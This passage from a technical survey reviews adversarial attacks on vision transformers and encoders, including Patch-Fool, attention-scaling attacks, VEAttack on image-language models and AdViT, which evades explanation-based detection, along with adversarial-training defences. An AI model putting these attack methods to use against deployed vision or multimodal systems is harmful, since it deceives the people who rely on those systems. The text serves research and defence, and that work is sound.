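
An attention block multiplies a map $A$ by value vectors $V$. If an attack changes these to $A'$ and $V'$, the change in the output splits exactly into two parts:

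$$A'V' - AV = (A' - A)\,V' + A\,(V' - V)$$

The first part comes from the shift in attention, and the second from the change in the patches' values. In the three-patch example, the first part alone changed the output's sign. Lowering all three values by 0.18 with the attention weights fixed would also take the output from +0.09 to −0.09, but the attention maps would not change. A shift in attention can therefore cause an error, accompany an error caused by changed values, or be absent when an error occurs.

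Visible adversarial patches give the clearest evidence that attention can cause errors. In *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021) replaced one of an image's 196 patches with an optimised pattern that could use any colours. This fooled DeiT-S on 61.5% of images and a similarly trained ResNet-50 on 30.6%. Rollout maps showed the transformer's attention moving to the altered patch. Dividing the attention scores by a number greater than one, which flattens the attention weights, made the attack succeed less often.

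Unlike a patch attack, a one-level attack spreads a faint change over the whole image, so no single patch stands out. The maps that Kim and colleagues measured kept most of their shape. When Gu and colleagues limited the change to eight levels within one patch, the attack fooled their smaller transformer, DeiT-tiny, on 11.2% of images, compared with 63.3% without the limit. Their analysis of how an altered patch affects the output includes only the first part of the split above, so it describes a patch that takes over the attention weights better than it describes a faint change to every patch.

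*Give Me Your Attention* (2022) describes attacks that push an adversarial patch's key towards the queries of the other patches, so that those patches attend heavily to it. The attacks could target any layer. Although the patch was visible, some attacks caused misclassification with only minor changes to the last layer's attention map, so checking that map alone would have missed the cause.

*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) argues that attention maps provide correlational evidence, and that finding out which components drive a model's answer requires intervening in the computation. Islam and colleagues intervened on neurons rather than attention maps. They used a small factor, typically 0.1, to scale down the activations of neurons that became important only on attacked images. This raised ViT-B's accuracy from 0% to 71.6% on images from their CLS-matching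 attack and from 11.7% to 71.3% on images from 100-step PGD, while clean accuracy fell from 88.0% to 85.7%.

Damping neurons in layer 0 alone restored high accuracy, while damping only the last few layers left it near zero. Damping thus failed in the layers with the largest measured differences, which suggests that small changes in the early layers cause much of the late divergence. However, Islam and colleagues report no control in which they damped equally many randomly chosen neurons, so the damping may have worked by disturbing a delicate perturbation, as the image filters tested in 2021 did. They also don't say whether they computed the attacks against the damped network. If they used the undamped network, the accuracies are weak evidence of how well damping would work against an attacker who knows of it, though they are still evidence of where the error arises.

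Activation patching is a more precise method, in which the experimenter runs a model on two inputs, copies selected internal values from one run into the other, and checks whether the answer changes. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) applied it to vision transformers that count objects in simple images. Copying the vector for an additional object changed the answer from one to two only in early layers. In the middle layers, copying the vector of the other object from a one-object image into the two-object run changed the answer from two to one. The information that determines the count evidently moves between patches as it passes through the network, so a test of one layer could miss it.

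The same method could separate an attack's effect on attention from its effect on the value vectors. One run would process the attacked image with all 144 attention maps replaced by those from the clean image. If this restored the correct label, the error would depend on the shift in attention. A second run would combine the attacked maps with the clean value vectors to test whether the shift in attention is enough to cause the error. A limited search of the literature found neither experiment on a vision transformer attacked with one-level pixel changes.

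Such a test would need controls because the clean maps contain information about the clean image, such as the outline of the main object. Inserting them might therefore restore the correct label even if the original error came through the values. Maps from a copy of the image with random one-level noise would help to check how much any disturbance matters. A complementary test would compute a new one-level attack while holding the maps at their clean values. If this attack succeeded as often as an ordinary one, an attacker would not need to change the attention maps.

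## 2022 to 2026: attacks designed for transformers

The attacks used on vision transformers in 2021 need only a gradient or a score and do not depend on the model's architecture. Later attacks use features specific to transformers, such as the patches, the attention maps and the separate output vector for each patch. Researchers mostly tested these later attacks with pixel changes of two levels or more, so each attack's relevance to one-level changes has to be judged separately.

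### Drawing attention to one patch

Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Patch-Fool*, asked what kind of perturbation makes a vision transformer less robust than a convolutional network. They first tried ordinary attacks on the whole image, and their results agree with those from 2021. Twenty steps of PGD left DeiT-S with 11.4% accuracy at 0.77 of a level and 2.9% at 1.3 levels, and left ResNet-50 with 1.4% and 0.2%. AutoAttack at 0.77 of a level left DeiT-S with 7.7% and ResNet-50 with 1.2%.

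They also compared DeiT-S attention maps for a clean image and for a copy attacked with PGD under a true L∞ limit of 0.77 of a level. An attack of this size makes most of the model's correct answers wrong, but the maps, averaged over heads and drawn for one central patch, stayed similar in all the layers shown. This is one example and not a measurement over many images, though it agrees with the high correlations that Kim and colleagues found.

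Fu and colleagues concluded that attention resists faint changes spread over the image, and designed an attack that puts everything into one patch:

$$\max_{p,\,E} \; J(X + \mathbb{1}_p \odot E,\; y)$$

$X$ is the row of patches, $p$ is the chosen patch, $E$ is the change and $J$ is the loss. The vector $\mathbb{1}_p$ sets the change to zero everywhere except in patch $p$. The attack does not limit how much colour values can change inside that patch, so the result is a visible square of noise.

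To choose the patch, the attacker runs the clean image through the model and adds up the attention that each patch receives in layer 5 from all patches in all heads. The patch with the highest total becomes the target. Layers after the sixth are a worse guide, probably because their vectors already mix information from many patches. The attacker then raises a loss with two terms:

$$J = J_{\text{CE}} + \alpha \sum_{l} \sum_{h,i} A^{(l,h)}_{ip}$$

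$J_{\text{CE}}$ is the usual classification loss. The double sum is the attention that patch $p$ receives from every patch $i$ in every head $h$ and layer $l$, and α is 0.002.

These two goals can conflict, because the change that attracts the most attention may make the correct label more likely. If the gradient of an attention term points against the classification gradient, the attack removes the opposing part. For example, if the classification gradient is (1, 0) and the attention gradient is (−0.5, 1), the attack changes the attention gradient to (0, 1). With one patch altered, DeiT-B kept 22.1% accuracy when the attack used only the classification loss, 63.5% when it added the attention terms without this correction, and 19.0% when it added them with the correction. Attracting attention is therefore a poor goal in itself, and most of the damage comes from the classification loss. Choosing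 the patch by attention also helped only slightly, lowering accuracy to 22.1% from the 24.8% obtained with a random patch.

*Patch-Fool* ran for 250 steps on 2,500 ImageNet images. For a fair comparison, Fu and colleagues chose the patch for ResNets by the size of the gradient in each patch. A milder version of the attack limits how much each colour value can change. The table gives accuracy in percent for DeiT-S and ResNet-50, which classify 79.5% and 76.2% of clean images correctly.

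| Budget within the patch | DeiT-S, one patch | ResNet-50, one patch | DeiT-S, four patches | ResNet-50, four patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 66.8 | 51.2 | 28.3 | 15.0 |
| 16/255 | 60.6 | 43.7 | 7.3 | 5.9 |
| 32/255 | 45.8 | 35.2 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| 64/255 | 30.8 | 29.2 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| 128/255 | 14.5 | 24.6 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| No limit | 6.3 | 24.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The transformer is the weaker model only when the attack changes values by at least 32 levels in four patches, or at least 128 levels in one. Fu and colleagues report no results for budgets below eight levels. A one-level attack on a patch can do no more damage than the best eight-level attack, and it leaves most of a one-level budget unused. Changing every value in one patch by eight levels gives a total change of 6,144 levels, whereas changing every value in the image by one level gives 150,528.

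Another version of Patch-Fool limits the number of altered pixels. With about 250 pixels altered inside one patch, DeiT-S kept 7.9% accuracy and ResNet-50 kept 24.0%. With the same number spread over the whole image, DeiT-S kept 3.6% and ResNet-50 kept 0.2%. Fu and colleagues infer that transformers lose their advantage when an attack is strong and concentrated. A one-level attack is weak and spread out, so these results give no reason to expect transformers to do worse than ResNets against it.

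### Does the softmax hide gradients from the attacker?

Jain and Dutta argue in *Towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (2024) that rounding in the softmax of every attention block makes standard attacks underestimate how vulnerable transformers are. A convolutional classifier normally has a softmax only at the output, where rounding had already made defensive distillation look robust.

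For a row with two scores that differ by Δ, the smaller attention weight is

$$A_2 = \frac{e^{-\Delta}}{1+e^{-\Delta}}$$

and the rate at which either weight changes with its own score is $A_1A_2$. With a gap of 2, the smaller weight is 0.12 and the rate is 0.10. With a gap of 20, both are about 2 × 10⁻⁹. With a gap of 110, both are about 1.7 × 10⁻⁴⁸. The smallest positive number in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores the weight as exactly zero, and the gradient through it is zero too. This is called underflow. In 16-bit arithmetic, which many systems use to save memory, it already happens at a gap of about 17.

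Jain and Dutta measured the gap between the highest and second-highest score in a normally trained ViT-B/16. Their histograms extend to about 40 in the first block, 200 in the sixth and 1,000 in the twelfth. Going by these figures, some rows in the later blocks underflow.

Underflow alone is an unconvincing explanation, however. With a gap of 110, rounding removes a gradient of about 10⁻⁴⁸, but the contributions through the value vectors and the residual connections are normally larger by dozens of orders of magnitude. PGD uses only the signs of the total gradient, and restoring the lost term would hardly ever change one. Saturation is a more likely cause. At a large gap the attention weight is almost constant, so even an exact gradient would not reveal that a much larger shift in the scores could redirect attention. Dividing the scores by 100 reduces the gap to 1.1 and raises the rate $A_1A_2$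 to 0.19. This would help the attacker whether the problem was rounding or saturation, so its success does not distinguish between them.

The Adaptive Attention Scaling (AAS) attack finds a separate factor $s$ for each attention block and computes

$$\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{s\,qk^{\top}}{\sqrt{D_h}}\right)v$$

The search takes ten gradient steps on clean training images to find factors between 10⁻⁷ and 1 that change the blocks' outputs as much as possible. The factors then stay fixed while an ordinary attack runs on the rescaled model. Jain and Dutta combined this rescaling with PGD and with GAMA, an attack that uses a margin loss and at first also pushes the model's output away from its output on the clean image. The table gives accuracy in percent for adversarially trained ViT-B/16 models under 100 steps of each attack. ImageNet-100 is a random subset of 100 ImageNet classes.

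| Data and budget | PGD | PGD with AAS | GAMA | GAMA with AAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 4/255 | 72.1 | 69.8 | 70.9 | 69.2 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 61.1 | 58.0 | 59.8 | 57.6 |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 43.0 | 35.4 | 40.0 | 35.0 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 30.0 | 27.0 | 29.0 | 26.1 |
| ImageNet-100, 8/255 | 29.8 | 26.1 | 28.1 | 25.6 |

These figures probably describe a different model from the one under test. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 changes from 87.43% to 87.31% when AAS is added, but no attack can change how a model classifies unaltered images. Jain and Dutta explain in the paper's *Supplementary* that the attacker receives the model with its new factors already in place. Rescaling may therefore have weakened the model and caused some of the lost accuracy. A cleaner test would compute the adversarial images on the rescaled model and then run the original model on them.

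One of their side results is also hard to explain. Multiplying all attention scores by 0.0001 lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 87.4% to 86.2%. This scaling shrinks a gap of 100 between two scores to 0.01, which makes their attention weights almost equal. Either the model hardly depends on its attention weights, or the scaling was not applied as described.

AutoAttack gives better evidence that PGD overstates robustness in these models. On another adversarially trained ViT-B/16, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 59.1% under PGD, 54.2% under PGD with AAS and 53.1% under AutoAttack, so PGD overstated accuracy by at least six points. AutoAttack found more errors than AAS but needed much more computation. When Jain and Dutta also rescaled the attention scores at intervals during training, accuracy under AutoAttack rose to 56.6%. Because AutoAttack does not depend on AAS, this gain supports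 the idea that large attention scores interfere with training.

The reported tests of AAS do not include one-level changes. With PGD on CIFAR-10, the gain from AAS shrank from 7.6 points at 16 levels to 3.1 at eight and 2.4 at four, so it may be smaller still at one level for adversarially trained models. For ordinary models, the size of the gain hardly matters, because standard attacks near one level already leave them with so little accuracy.

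### Attacks that need no label

Many systems use a vision transformer as an encoder, which turns an image into vectors that other programs use. CLIP, for instance, is trained to give a photograph and its caption similar vectors, and DINOv2 supplies features for estimating depth or outlining objects. An attacker can disturb the encoder's output without knowing the correct label or even the task, and one altered image may cause errors in every program that uses the encoder.

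Silva, Becattini and Seidenari (2025), in *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks*, attacked both the attention map of the last layer and the final vectors. Their attention loss multiplies each clean weight by the corresponding attacked weight and averages the products:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{atn}} = \sum_h \frac{1}{(N-1)^2}\sum_{r,c \geq 2} A^{\text{clean}}_{h,r,c}\,A^{\text{adv}}_{h,r,c}$$

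$N$ is the number of vectors including the CLS token, and starting the index at 2 leaves that token out. If a row of clean weights is 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the sum of products is 0.54 when the attack leaves the row unchanged and 0.18 when it reverses the order. Minimising the loss therefore moves attention towards the patches that received the least.

A second loss measures the distance between clean and attacked vectors. The paper's formula minimises the sum of both losses, which would pull the vectors together, but the attack works, so it must in practice maximise the distance. It runs the Adam optimiser for 250 steps and rebalances the two losses at each step. The table compares the attention loss, the vector loss and their combination.

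| Task and encoder | Budget | Measure | No attack | Attention | Vectors | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, ViT-B/16 | 2/255 | Attack success | – | 86.4% | 97.9% | 98.4% |
| Matching photographs to class names, CLIP ViT-B/16 | 8/255 | Accuracy | – | 1.0% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Outlining objects, DINOv2 ViT-S/14 | 8/255 | Overlap with correct regions | 0.420 | 0.008 | 0.026 | 0.008 |
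| Estimating depth, DINOv2 ViT-S/14 | 8/255 | Root-mean-square error | 0.49 | 1.50 | 1.44 | 1.46 |

With a budget of two levels, the label-free attack on classification succeeded almost as often as PGD, which used the labels and succeeded on 99.9% of images. Single-step FGSM also reached 99.9%, which is surprisingly high compared with the test by Bhojanapalli and colleagues, where ViT-B/16 kept about 31% accuracy under one-level FGSM. In a caption search on COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, a two-level attack on CLIP's image encoder stopped the correct caption from ranking first for 99.8% of images.

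Silva and colleagues attribute the differences to the kind of task, since classification needs the overall meaning of an image, whereas estimating depth and outlining objects need spatial relations. The structure of the last layer suggests a more specific reason. The classifier uses only the CLS vector, which in the last layer depends on the CLS row of the attention map. The attention loss excludes this row and covers only the attention between patches. Changing the attention between patches in the last layer cannot change the label by itself, so the attack must have changed the label through disturbances in earlier layers, which also reach the CLS token. Programs that outline objects or estimate depth use the patch outputs, and on those tasks the attention loss did at least as well as the vector loss.

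So an 86.4% success rate with an attention loss does not show that shifted attention causes 86.4% of the errors. The DINOv2 tests also used the larger budget of eight levels, so they provide little evidence about whether that encoder withstands one-level changes.

Mei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *VEAttack*, chose their target with the same distinction in mind. They attacked image–language models, which answer questions about a picture or describe it. In such a model a vision encoder, usually CLIP, produces patch vectors, a small connecting layer converts them, and a language model reads the result along with the text. The attacker knows only the encoder. Earlier attacks had pushed the encoder's class vector away from its clean value, although the language model normally reads the patch vectors. VEAttack changes the patch vectors directly:

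$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \leq \varepsilon} \; -\cos\big(f_V(x+\delta),\, f_V(x)\big)$$

Because $f_V$ outputs all the patch vectors, the attack turns them away from their original directions. It uses PGD with 100 steps of one level each, at budgets of two and four levels.

Mei and colleagues prove two results about this choice. First, if the connecting layer is a matrix $W$ whose smallest singular value $\sigma_{\min}$ is positive, a change of length $d$ in the patch vectors changes the language model's input by at least $\sigma_{\min}d$. This guarantee may be weak. If $\sigma_{\min}$ is 0.01, a change of length 10 in the patch vectors guarantees a change of only 0.1 in the input, and the model may still give the same answer. Second, under their assumptions, an attack on the class vector changes the patch vectors at most about $3/\sqrt{n}$ times as much as a direct attack of equal size,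 where $n$ is the number of patches. For CLIP's ViT-L/14 encoder, $\sqrt{n}$ is 16, so the ratio is below a fifth. In their measurements, attacking the patches directly also produced a much larger change.

The attack lowered performance by 94.5% on describing images and by 75.7% on answering questions about them. These are relative losses, so the captioning score fell to about an eighteenth of its clean value. Mei and colleagues evaluated attacks on 500 images per test, using models including LLaVA-1.5 and OpenFlamingo. Attacking the encoder has a practical advantage, because an attack on the full model, computed for one task with four-level pixel changes, did little harm on the other task.

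Both studies show that an attacker needs neither labels nor access to the rest of the system, but the experiments described here used budgets of at least two levels. It is not known how much of the damage would remain at half the smaller budget. Substantial damage is likely, because ordinary attacks on classifiers almost always succeed at about one level.

### Changing the label and keeping the explanation

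If attacks disturbed attention in a recognisable way, a defender could compare each incoming image's attention map with those of normal images and reject suspicious ones. This would easily catch Patch-Fool, which is designed to draw attention to one square. But an attacker who expects such a check can add evading it to the attack's objective, as Carlini and Wagner did with MagNet's detectors.

Abdukhamidov, Abuhamad and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Illusion of Security via Interpretation*, introduced an attack of this kind, called AdViT. It looks for an altered image $\hat{x}$ that meets three conditions. The classifier $F$ must give it a wrong label, an interpreter $G$ must produce nearly the same explanation as for the original image, and a person must not notice the change:

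$$F(\hat{x}) \neq c, \qquad G(\hat{x};F) \approx G(x;F), \qquad \hat{x} \approx x$$

Here $c$ is the original class. The attack optimises a single loss for both misclassification and similarity between the explanations. It also applies the final classifier head after every block, without retraining, to get a separate set of scores from each.

Abdukhamidov and colleagues used their attack, AdViT, against two interpreters. Like attention rollout, the Transformer Interpreter multiplies attention maps across layers, but it first weights each map by its gradient and by a relevance score for the predicted class, and drops negative contributions. IA-RED² scores each patch for how informative it is and removes those below a threshold. In the main results, the attack succeeded on every image, on models that included DeiT, Swin and the plain vision transformer. The models gave wrong labels with up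 to 98% confidence, and the explanations stayed close to those for the clean images. AdViT also worked against several kinds of image preprocessing and against adversarial training.

They state these results without a budget, so the 100% success rate may not hold for one-level changes. A tight budget could make the attack harder, because the same limited changes must now satisfy two goals. But the second goal may add little difficulty, since the faint whole-image attacks that Kim and colleagues and Fu and colleagues examined left attention maps mostly unchanged, although they were not designed to.

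An attention map that looks normal is therefore weak evidence that an image is safe. Abdukhamidov and colleagues suggest training a separate detector on the explanations, using an image network with a second classifier on top. This detector might pick up traces that a simple comparison misses, but a fair test would need an adaptive attack.

### Attacking without access to the model

All of these attacks require the weights of at least the encoder. An attacker without them has to fall back on a transfer attack. Several methods try to keep the change from fitting the substitute model too closely, and Silva and colleagues review the main ones for transformers:

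- Pay No Attention leaves out the gradients of the attention blocks when it works backwards through the network. It also computes each step from a random subset of the patches.
- Token Gradient Regularization reduces the variation in the gradients of individual patch vectors as they pass back through the model.
- Self-Ensemble attacks the CLS token after every layer, using one shared classifier head. A further step trains a small module to make the early CLS vectors more useful for this.

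Researchers usually test transfer attacks with budgets much larger than one level, often 16 levels. According to Mei and colleagues, attacks on image–language models through a substitute also need large changes and often work poorly when the budget is small. A large budget helps because an attack can succeed even if its changes are only partly right for the target. At one level, a perturbation has to match the target's filters closely, and the 2021 tests between transformers and ResNets showed that it seldom does.

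Silva and colleagues provide a little evidence on transfer between transformers. They computed attacks on CLIP's ViT-B/16 and tested the images on ALBEF and TCL, two image–text models that also use vision transformers as encoders. The correct caption was no longer ranked first for 2.4% of images in ALBEF and 5.5% in TCL, compared with 99.1% in the attacked model. The best competing method, which also used the captions to compute the attack, reached only 3.9% and 6.4%. The paper states no budget for the transfer test, but its other caption searches used two levels. If this one did too, attacks transferred poorly even between similar architectures at twice the one-level budget.

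However, Mei and colleagues report that images computed on one encoder also harmed models with a different encoder, and that images computed on an adversarially trained encoder transferred more widely than those computed on an ordinary one. An attacker without access to the target might therefore do best to use a robust model as the substitute. One version of AdViT starts from a substitute model and improves the image with a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes and keeps the useful ones. Abdukhamidov and colleagues report 100% success for this version too, with up to 76% confidence in the wrong label. But this attacker can query the target and see its output, which a pure transfer attack does not allow.

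The danger from a one-level change thus depends heavily on what the attacker can obtain. Anyone building a service on a public encoder such as CLIP or DINOv2 should assume that attackers have the encoder's weights, even if everything after the encoder is secret.

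## 2022 to 2026: training the image encoder on perturbed images

An attacker who has an encoder's weights can compute perturbations against it, and so can the people who train it. In adversarial training, the defender attacks the model throughout training and adjusts the weights so that it classifies the attacked images correctly. The objective is the min-max problem of Mądry and colleagues:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \leq \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

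Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly, so for each batch of images the trainer runs a few steps of PGD against the current weights, often one to three on ImageNet, and then updates the weights on the resulting images. The next batch needs new perturbations because the weights have changed. Each PGD step takes a forward and a backward pass through the network, about as much computation as the weight update, so training with three steps takes roughly four times as much as ordinary training.

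Any defence that cleans the input needs to be compared with adversarial training, because both aim to raise robust accuracy. For a classifier with a cleaning step, $f(g(x))$, robust accuracy depends on the same inner maximum, computed for $g$ and $f$ together. An adversarially trained model needs no more computation to run than an ordinary model of the same design. A cleaning step adds computation for every image, so it is worth using only if it gives higher accuracy than adversarial training, either under attack or on clean images.

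Results for adversarially trained models are also easier to trust. Croce and colleagues accept a defence into RobustBench only if its gradients are generally non-zero and its forward pass has no random part and no optimisation loop. They argue that defences which break these rules often make gradient attacks harder without making the model much more robust. Many cleaning defences break at least one of the rules, but an adversarially trained vision transformer meets them all because it is an ordinary network with different weights.

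### A lighter recipe for transformers

Vision transformers normally need strong data augmentation because they have little built-in knowledge of images. The usual recipe blends pairs of training images (MixUp), pastes a rectangle from one image into another (CutMix), applies random distortions (RandAugment) and blanks out random areas (Random Erasing). Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal (2022) found in *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* that this recipe works badly for adversarial training. They first trained 32 small models on 100 ImageNet classes to compare settings, then tested the best combination on all 1,000 classes.

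Their main model was XCiT-S12, which has 26 million parameters. Its attention relates feature channels instead of patches, and small convolutions pass information between neighbouring patches, so it is not a plain vision transformer. The table shows what each change to the recipe added, with the changes applied cumulatively. Robust accuracies are for AutoAttack at four levels.

| Training of XCiT-S12 | Clean | AutoAttack, 4/255 |
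|---|---|---|
| Usual recipe | 71.68 | 28.70 |
| Budget rises from zero over the first 10 epochs | 71.98 | 29.36 |
| Only cropping, flipping and colour changes | 71.70 | 38.78 |
| Weight decay ten times as strong | 72.34 | 41.78 |

Most of the gain comes from dropping the strong augmentation. Debenedetti and colleagues think adversarial perturbations already make the training images hard enough, so further distortion uses up the model's capacity without helping it generalise. They also tracked the short attacks used during training and found them more effective against the model trained with the light recipe than against the one trained with the usual recipe, so the light recipe gave the model harder examples to learn from.

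The plain transformer DeiT-S gained less, going from 32.70% to 37.90%, still above the 35.5% that Bai and colleagues had reached with the same architecture. The light recipe also helped ConvNeXt-T, a modern convolutional network of similar size. It failed to train with the usual recipe but reached 44.44% with the light one, more than either small transformer.

The advice on augmentation may hold only for training runs of ordinary length. When Xu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *MIMIR*, pre-trained ViT-B and then trained it on CIFAR-10 for 800 epochs, strong augmentation raised accuracy under eight-level PGD from 60.26% to 62.75%.

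A weak attack can overstate a model's robustness. Debenedetti and colleagues trained XCiT-L12 with a single attack step, and under ten steps of PGD it was slightly more accurate than the smaller XCiT-M12 (52.22% against 51.50%). Under APGD-CE, the first attack in AutoAttack, it was less accurate (46.14% against 47.58%), and under the full AutoAttack its accuracy fell to 43.78%. Training it with two attack steps raised its accuracy under AutoAttack to 47.60%, the best in their study.

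Debenedetti and colleagues checked for gradient masking in two ways. The accuracy of XCiT-S12 fell smoothly as the budget grew and reached about zero at 16 levels, as it should if the attack works. And of 5,000 images, 2,345 survived the two gradient attacks that AutoAttack runs first, after which FAB broke one more and the gradient-free Square Attack broke none. (Those survivors are 46.9% of the images, which does not match the 41.78% reported for the model, and the paper does not explain the difference.)

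This robustness comes with lower accuracy on clean images. After 100 epochs of normal training, the three sizes of XCiT classified 80.4% to 82.7% of clean images correctly, about eight or nine percentage points more than after adversarial training. Cleaning defences might avoid this loss, because they can leave the classifier unchanged.

### First layers, scale and the highest scores

Once adversarial training worked on transformers, researchers studied which parts of the architecture contributed to robustness. Croce and Hein gave a ResNet-50 a first layer that cuts the image into patches and separate convolutions for each channel, then trained it for 100 epochs on images with pixels perturbed by up to four levels. Its accuracy under four-level attacks was 44.0%, compared with 36.7% for an unmodified ResNet-50 trained the same way and 41.7% for Debenedetti's XCiT-S12. Their ConvNeXt-T reached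 46.2%. Convolutional networks can therefore match transformers of this size when attacks are as large as the perturbations used in training.

The models differ more on attacks that the training did not include. Croce and Hein's adversarially trained DeiT-S kept 40.1% accuracy when the attacker could make any change with an L2 norm of up to 2, while the ConvNeXt-T kept 30.6% and an ordinary ResNet-50 between 15% and 20%. Much of this gap seems to come from the first layer. In shorter training runs, replacing only the first layer of a ResNet-50 with one that cuts the image into patches raised its accuracy under these L2 attacks from 16.7% to 35.4%, but made no useful difference under the L∞ limit.

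In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) by contrast replaced the transformer's patch embedding with a short stack of convolutions. They found that this improved robustness both at the trained budget and to L1 and L2 attacks the model had not seen in training. In the figures that Xu and colleagues collect, it raised a ViT-S from 44.04% to 48.08% at four levels and a ViT-B from 50.30% to 54.66%. These two findings are compatible, because a stack of small convolutions differs both from the single large linear map of a vision transformer and from the standard first layer of a ResNet. They suggest that the linear patch embedding is a weakness that adversarial training does not fully remove.

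Larger models and more data raised robust accuracy further. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) introduced AdvXL, a method that makes adversarial training practical for very large models. A plain ViT-g transformer trained this way on the web collection DataComp-1B beat the previous ImageNet record under L∞ AutoAttack by 11.4 points. The best earlier model in Xu and colleagues' comparison, a large Swin transformer, had 59.56%. If that was the previous record, AdvXL reached about 71% under pixel changes of up to four levels.

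On small images, transformers have not caught up with convolutional networks. In a RobustBench table for CIFAR-10 with entries up to 2024, which tests pixel changes of up to eight levels, the leading model is a wide ResNet with 73.71% robust accuracy. The highest-ranked transformer, an XCiT-L12, is 43rd with 57.58%. Some of the leading entries used large amounts of synthetic training data, so the ranking reflects differences in training as well as architecture.

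### Attention maps after adversarial training

Croce and Hein also plotted the attention maps of the CLS token in the last layer of two DeiT-S models, one trained normally and one trained adversarially at four levels. In the normal model, the maps of the six heads were mostly sparse and similar to one another. In the adversarially trained model, attention concentrated on the object, and each head attended to a different part of it. They compared these maps with those of DINO, a vision transformer trained without labels.

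A similar pattern appeared in XCiT, where the length of a patch's key vector indicates how salient the patch is. The normally trained model highlighted meaningful regions but also had strongly activated patches at random positions. The adversarially trained model did not have these stray patches.

The maps come from a handful of clean images, and the paper doesn't measure their clarity over a whole test set. They show that training at four levels changes which patches the model uses, but not whether the maps stay the same when someone attacks the model. Testing that would require comparing clean and attacked maps, as Kim and colleagues did on DeiT-S.

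Tests with visible patches provide some indirect evidence. Croce and Hein tried a 16 × 16 adversarial patch at every position on the patch grid and at every crossing of four patches, then optimised the most promising fifth of each kind of position for longer. A normally trained DeiT-S had 0% accuracy under this attack, and an adversarially trained one had 21.4%, although its training included no such attack. A normally trained ResNet-50 had 1.2% accuracy in the same test, far below the 24.0% reported under *Patch-Fool*. The test images differed, but the lower result weakens the claim that transformers are much more vulnerable than ResNets to a single unrestricted patch.

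*Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical analysis of a simplified model with one attention layer followed by a fixed linear layer. In the paper's artificial data, one patch carries a signal vector μ that determines the label, and the others are random noise. The attacker may change each patch by a vector of length τ.

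When τ is small compared with the length of μ, adversarial training proceeds much like ordinary training, and the model learns to attend to the signal. At moderate τ, the perturbations cancel the difference between signal and noise that attention would learn from. The attention weights then stay almost uniform and the transformer behaves like a linear model. Given enough data, it can still be robust in both cases, and the error under attack is at most

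$$\exp\!\left(-K\left(1-\frac{\tau}{\|\mu\|}\right)^{2}\right)$$

where $K$ grows with the number of dimensions and the strength of the signal relative to the noise. If $K$ is 10, the limit on the error is 0.03% when τ is a tenth of the signal's length and 8% when it is half.

The sharp attention maps that Croce and Hein drew look nothing like uniform attention, so either a budget of four levels counts as small for real photographs, or the simplified model leaves out something that matters. The theory gives its thresholds only up to unknown constants, so it doesn't show which case applies. If four levels is small, one level is too, and attention should remain trainable at one level.

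### MIMIR: rebuilding clean images from attacked ones

Xu and colleagues combined adversarial training with image reconstruction. Their method, MIMIR, starts from the masked autoencoder (MAE), a transformer trained to fill in hidden patches of an image. Each pre-training step proceeds as follows:

1. MIMIR hides 75% of the patches, chosen at random.
2. It changes the visible patches by up to eight levels, in the direction that most increases the error of the reconstruction. This takes one gradient step and no labels.
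3. The encoder turns the attacked visible patches into vectors $z$.
4. A small decoder rebuilds the whole image from $z$, and the training compares the result with the clean original.

The loss is

$$\|x - x_{\text{re}}\|^2_{\text{mean}} + \lambda\, I(x+\delta,\, z)$$

where $x_{\text{re}}$ is the rebuilt image and the first term is the mean squared error. The second term penalises mutual information, which measures how much the vectors $z$ reveal about the attacked image $x+\delta$. Exact mutual information is too hard to compute here, so Xu and colleagues use a substitute called HSIC, which measures the statistical dependence between two sets of vectors. They set λ to 0.00001.

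After 800 epochs of pretraining, MIMIR discards the decoder, adds a classifier head to the encoder and trains both adversarially with labels. Without the decoder, it does not clean images at inference. Unlike autoencoders trained on random noise, MIMIR computes its perturbations against the model itself.

The penalty discourages the encoder from keeping information about the photograph as well as about the perturbation, so it needs a justification. Xu and colleagues show that if the penalty is small, an ordinary classifier must often give different labels to the attacked image and the rebuilt one. This is desirable when the attacked image gets a wrong label, although the new label may also be wrong. An encoder that output the same vector for every image would reduce the mutual information to zero but lose all information about the photograph, so the method depends on the reconstruction term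 to prevent this.

They also offer a more intuitive argument, which assumes that image and perturbation are independent and splits the penalty into two parts:

$$I(x+\delta, z) = I(x,z) + I(\delta,z)$$

The equation is not true in general, even for independent quantities. If $x$ and δ are two fair coin tosses, each 0 or 1, and $z$ is their sum, the left side is 1.5 bits, while the two terms on the right are 0.5 bits each and add up to only 1 bit. An attack also depends on the image, so $x$ and δ are not independent in practice. Therefore, although reconstruction keeps the first term large, reducing the total does not necessarily remove information about the perturbation, and experiments are needed to determine whether the penalty helps.

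Xu and colleagues report such experiments for ViT-S on ImageNet. Except in the last row, the adversarial fine-tuning lasted 100 epochs.

| Pre-training | Attack used in fine-tuning | Clean | AutoAttack, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | PGD, 1 step | 66.02 | 31.40 |
| Ordinary training with labels | PGD, 1 step | 67.04 | 33.70 |
| MAE | PGD, 1 step | 69.98 | 35.64 |
| MIMIR | PGD, 1 step | 71.02 | 37.22 |
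| MIMIR | PGD, 2 steps | 70.78 | 38.16 |
| MIMIR | APGD, 2 steps | 68.78 | 42.86 |
| MIMIR | APGD, 2 steps, 300 epochs | 71.00 | 46.10 |

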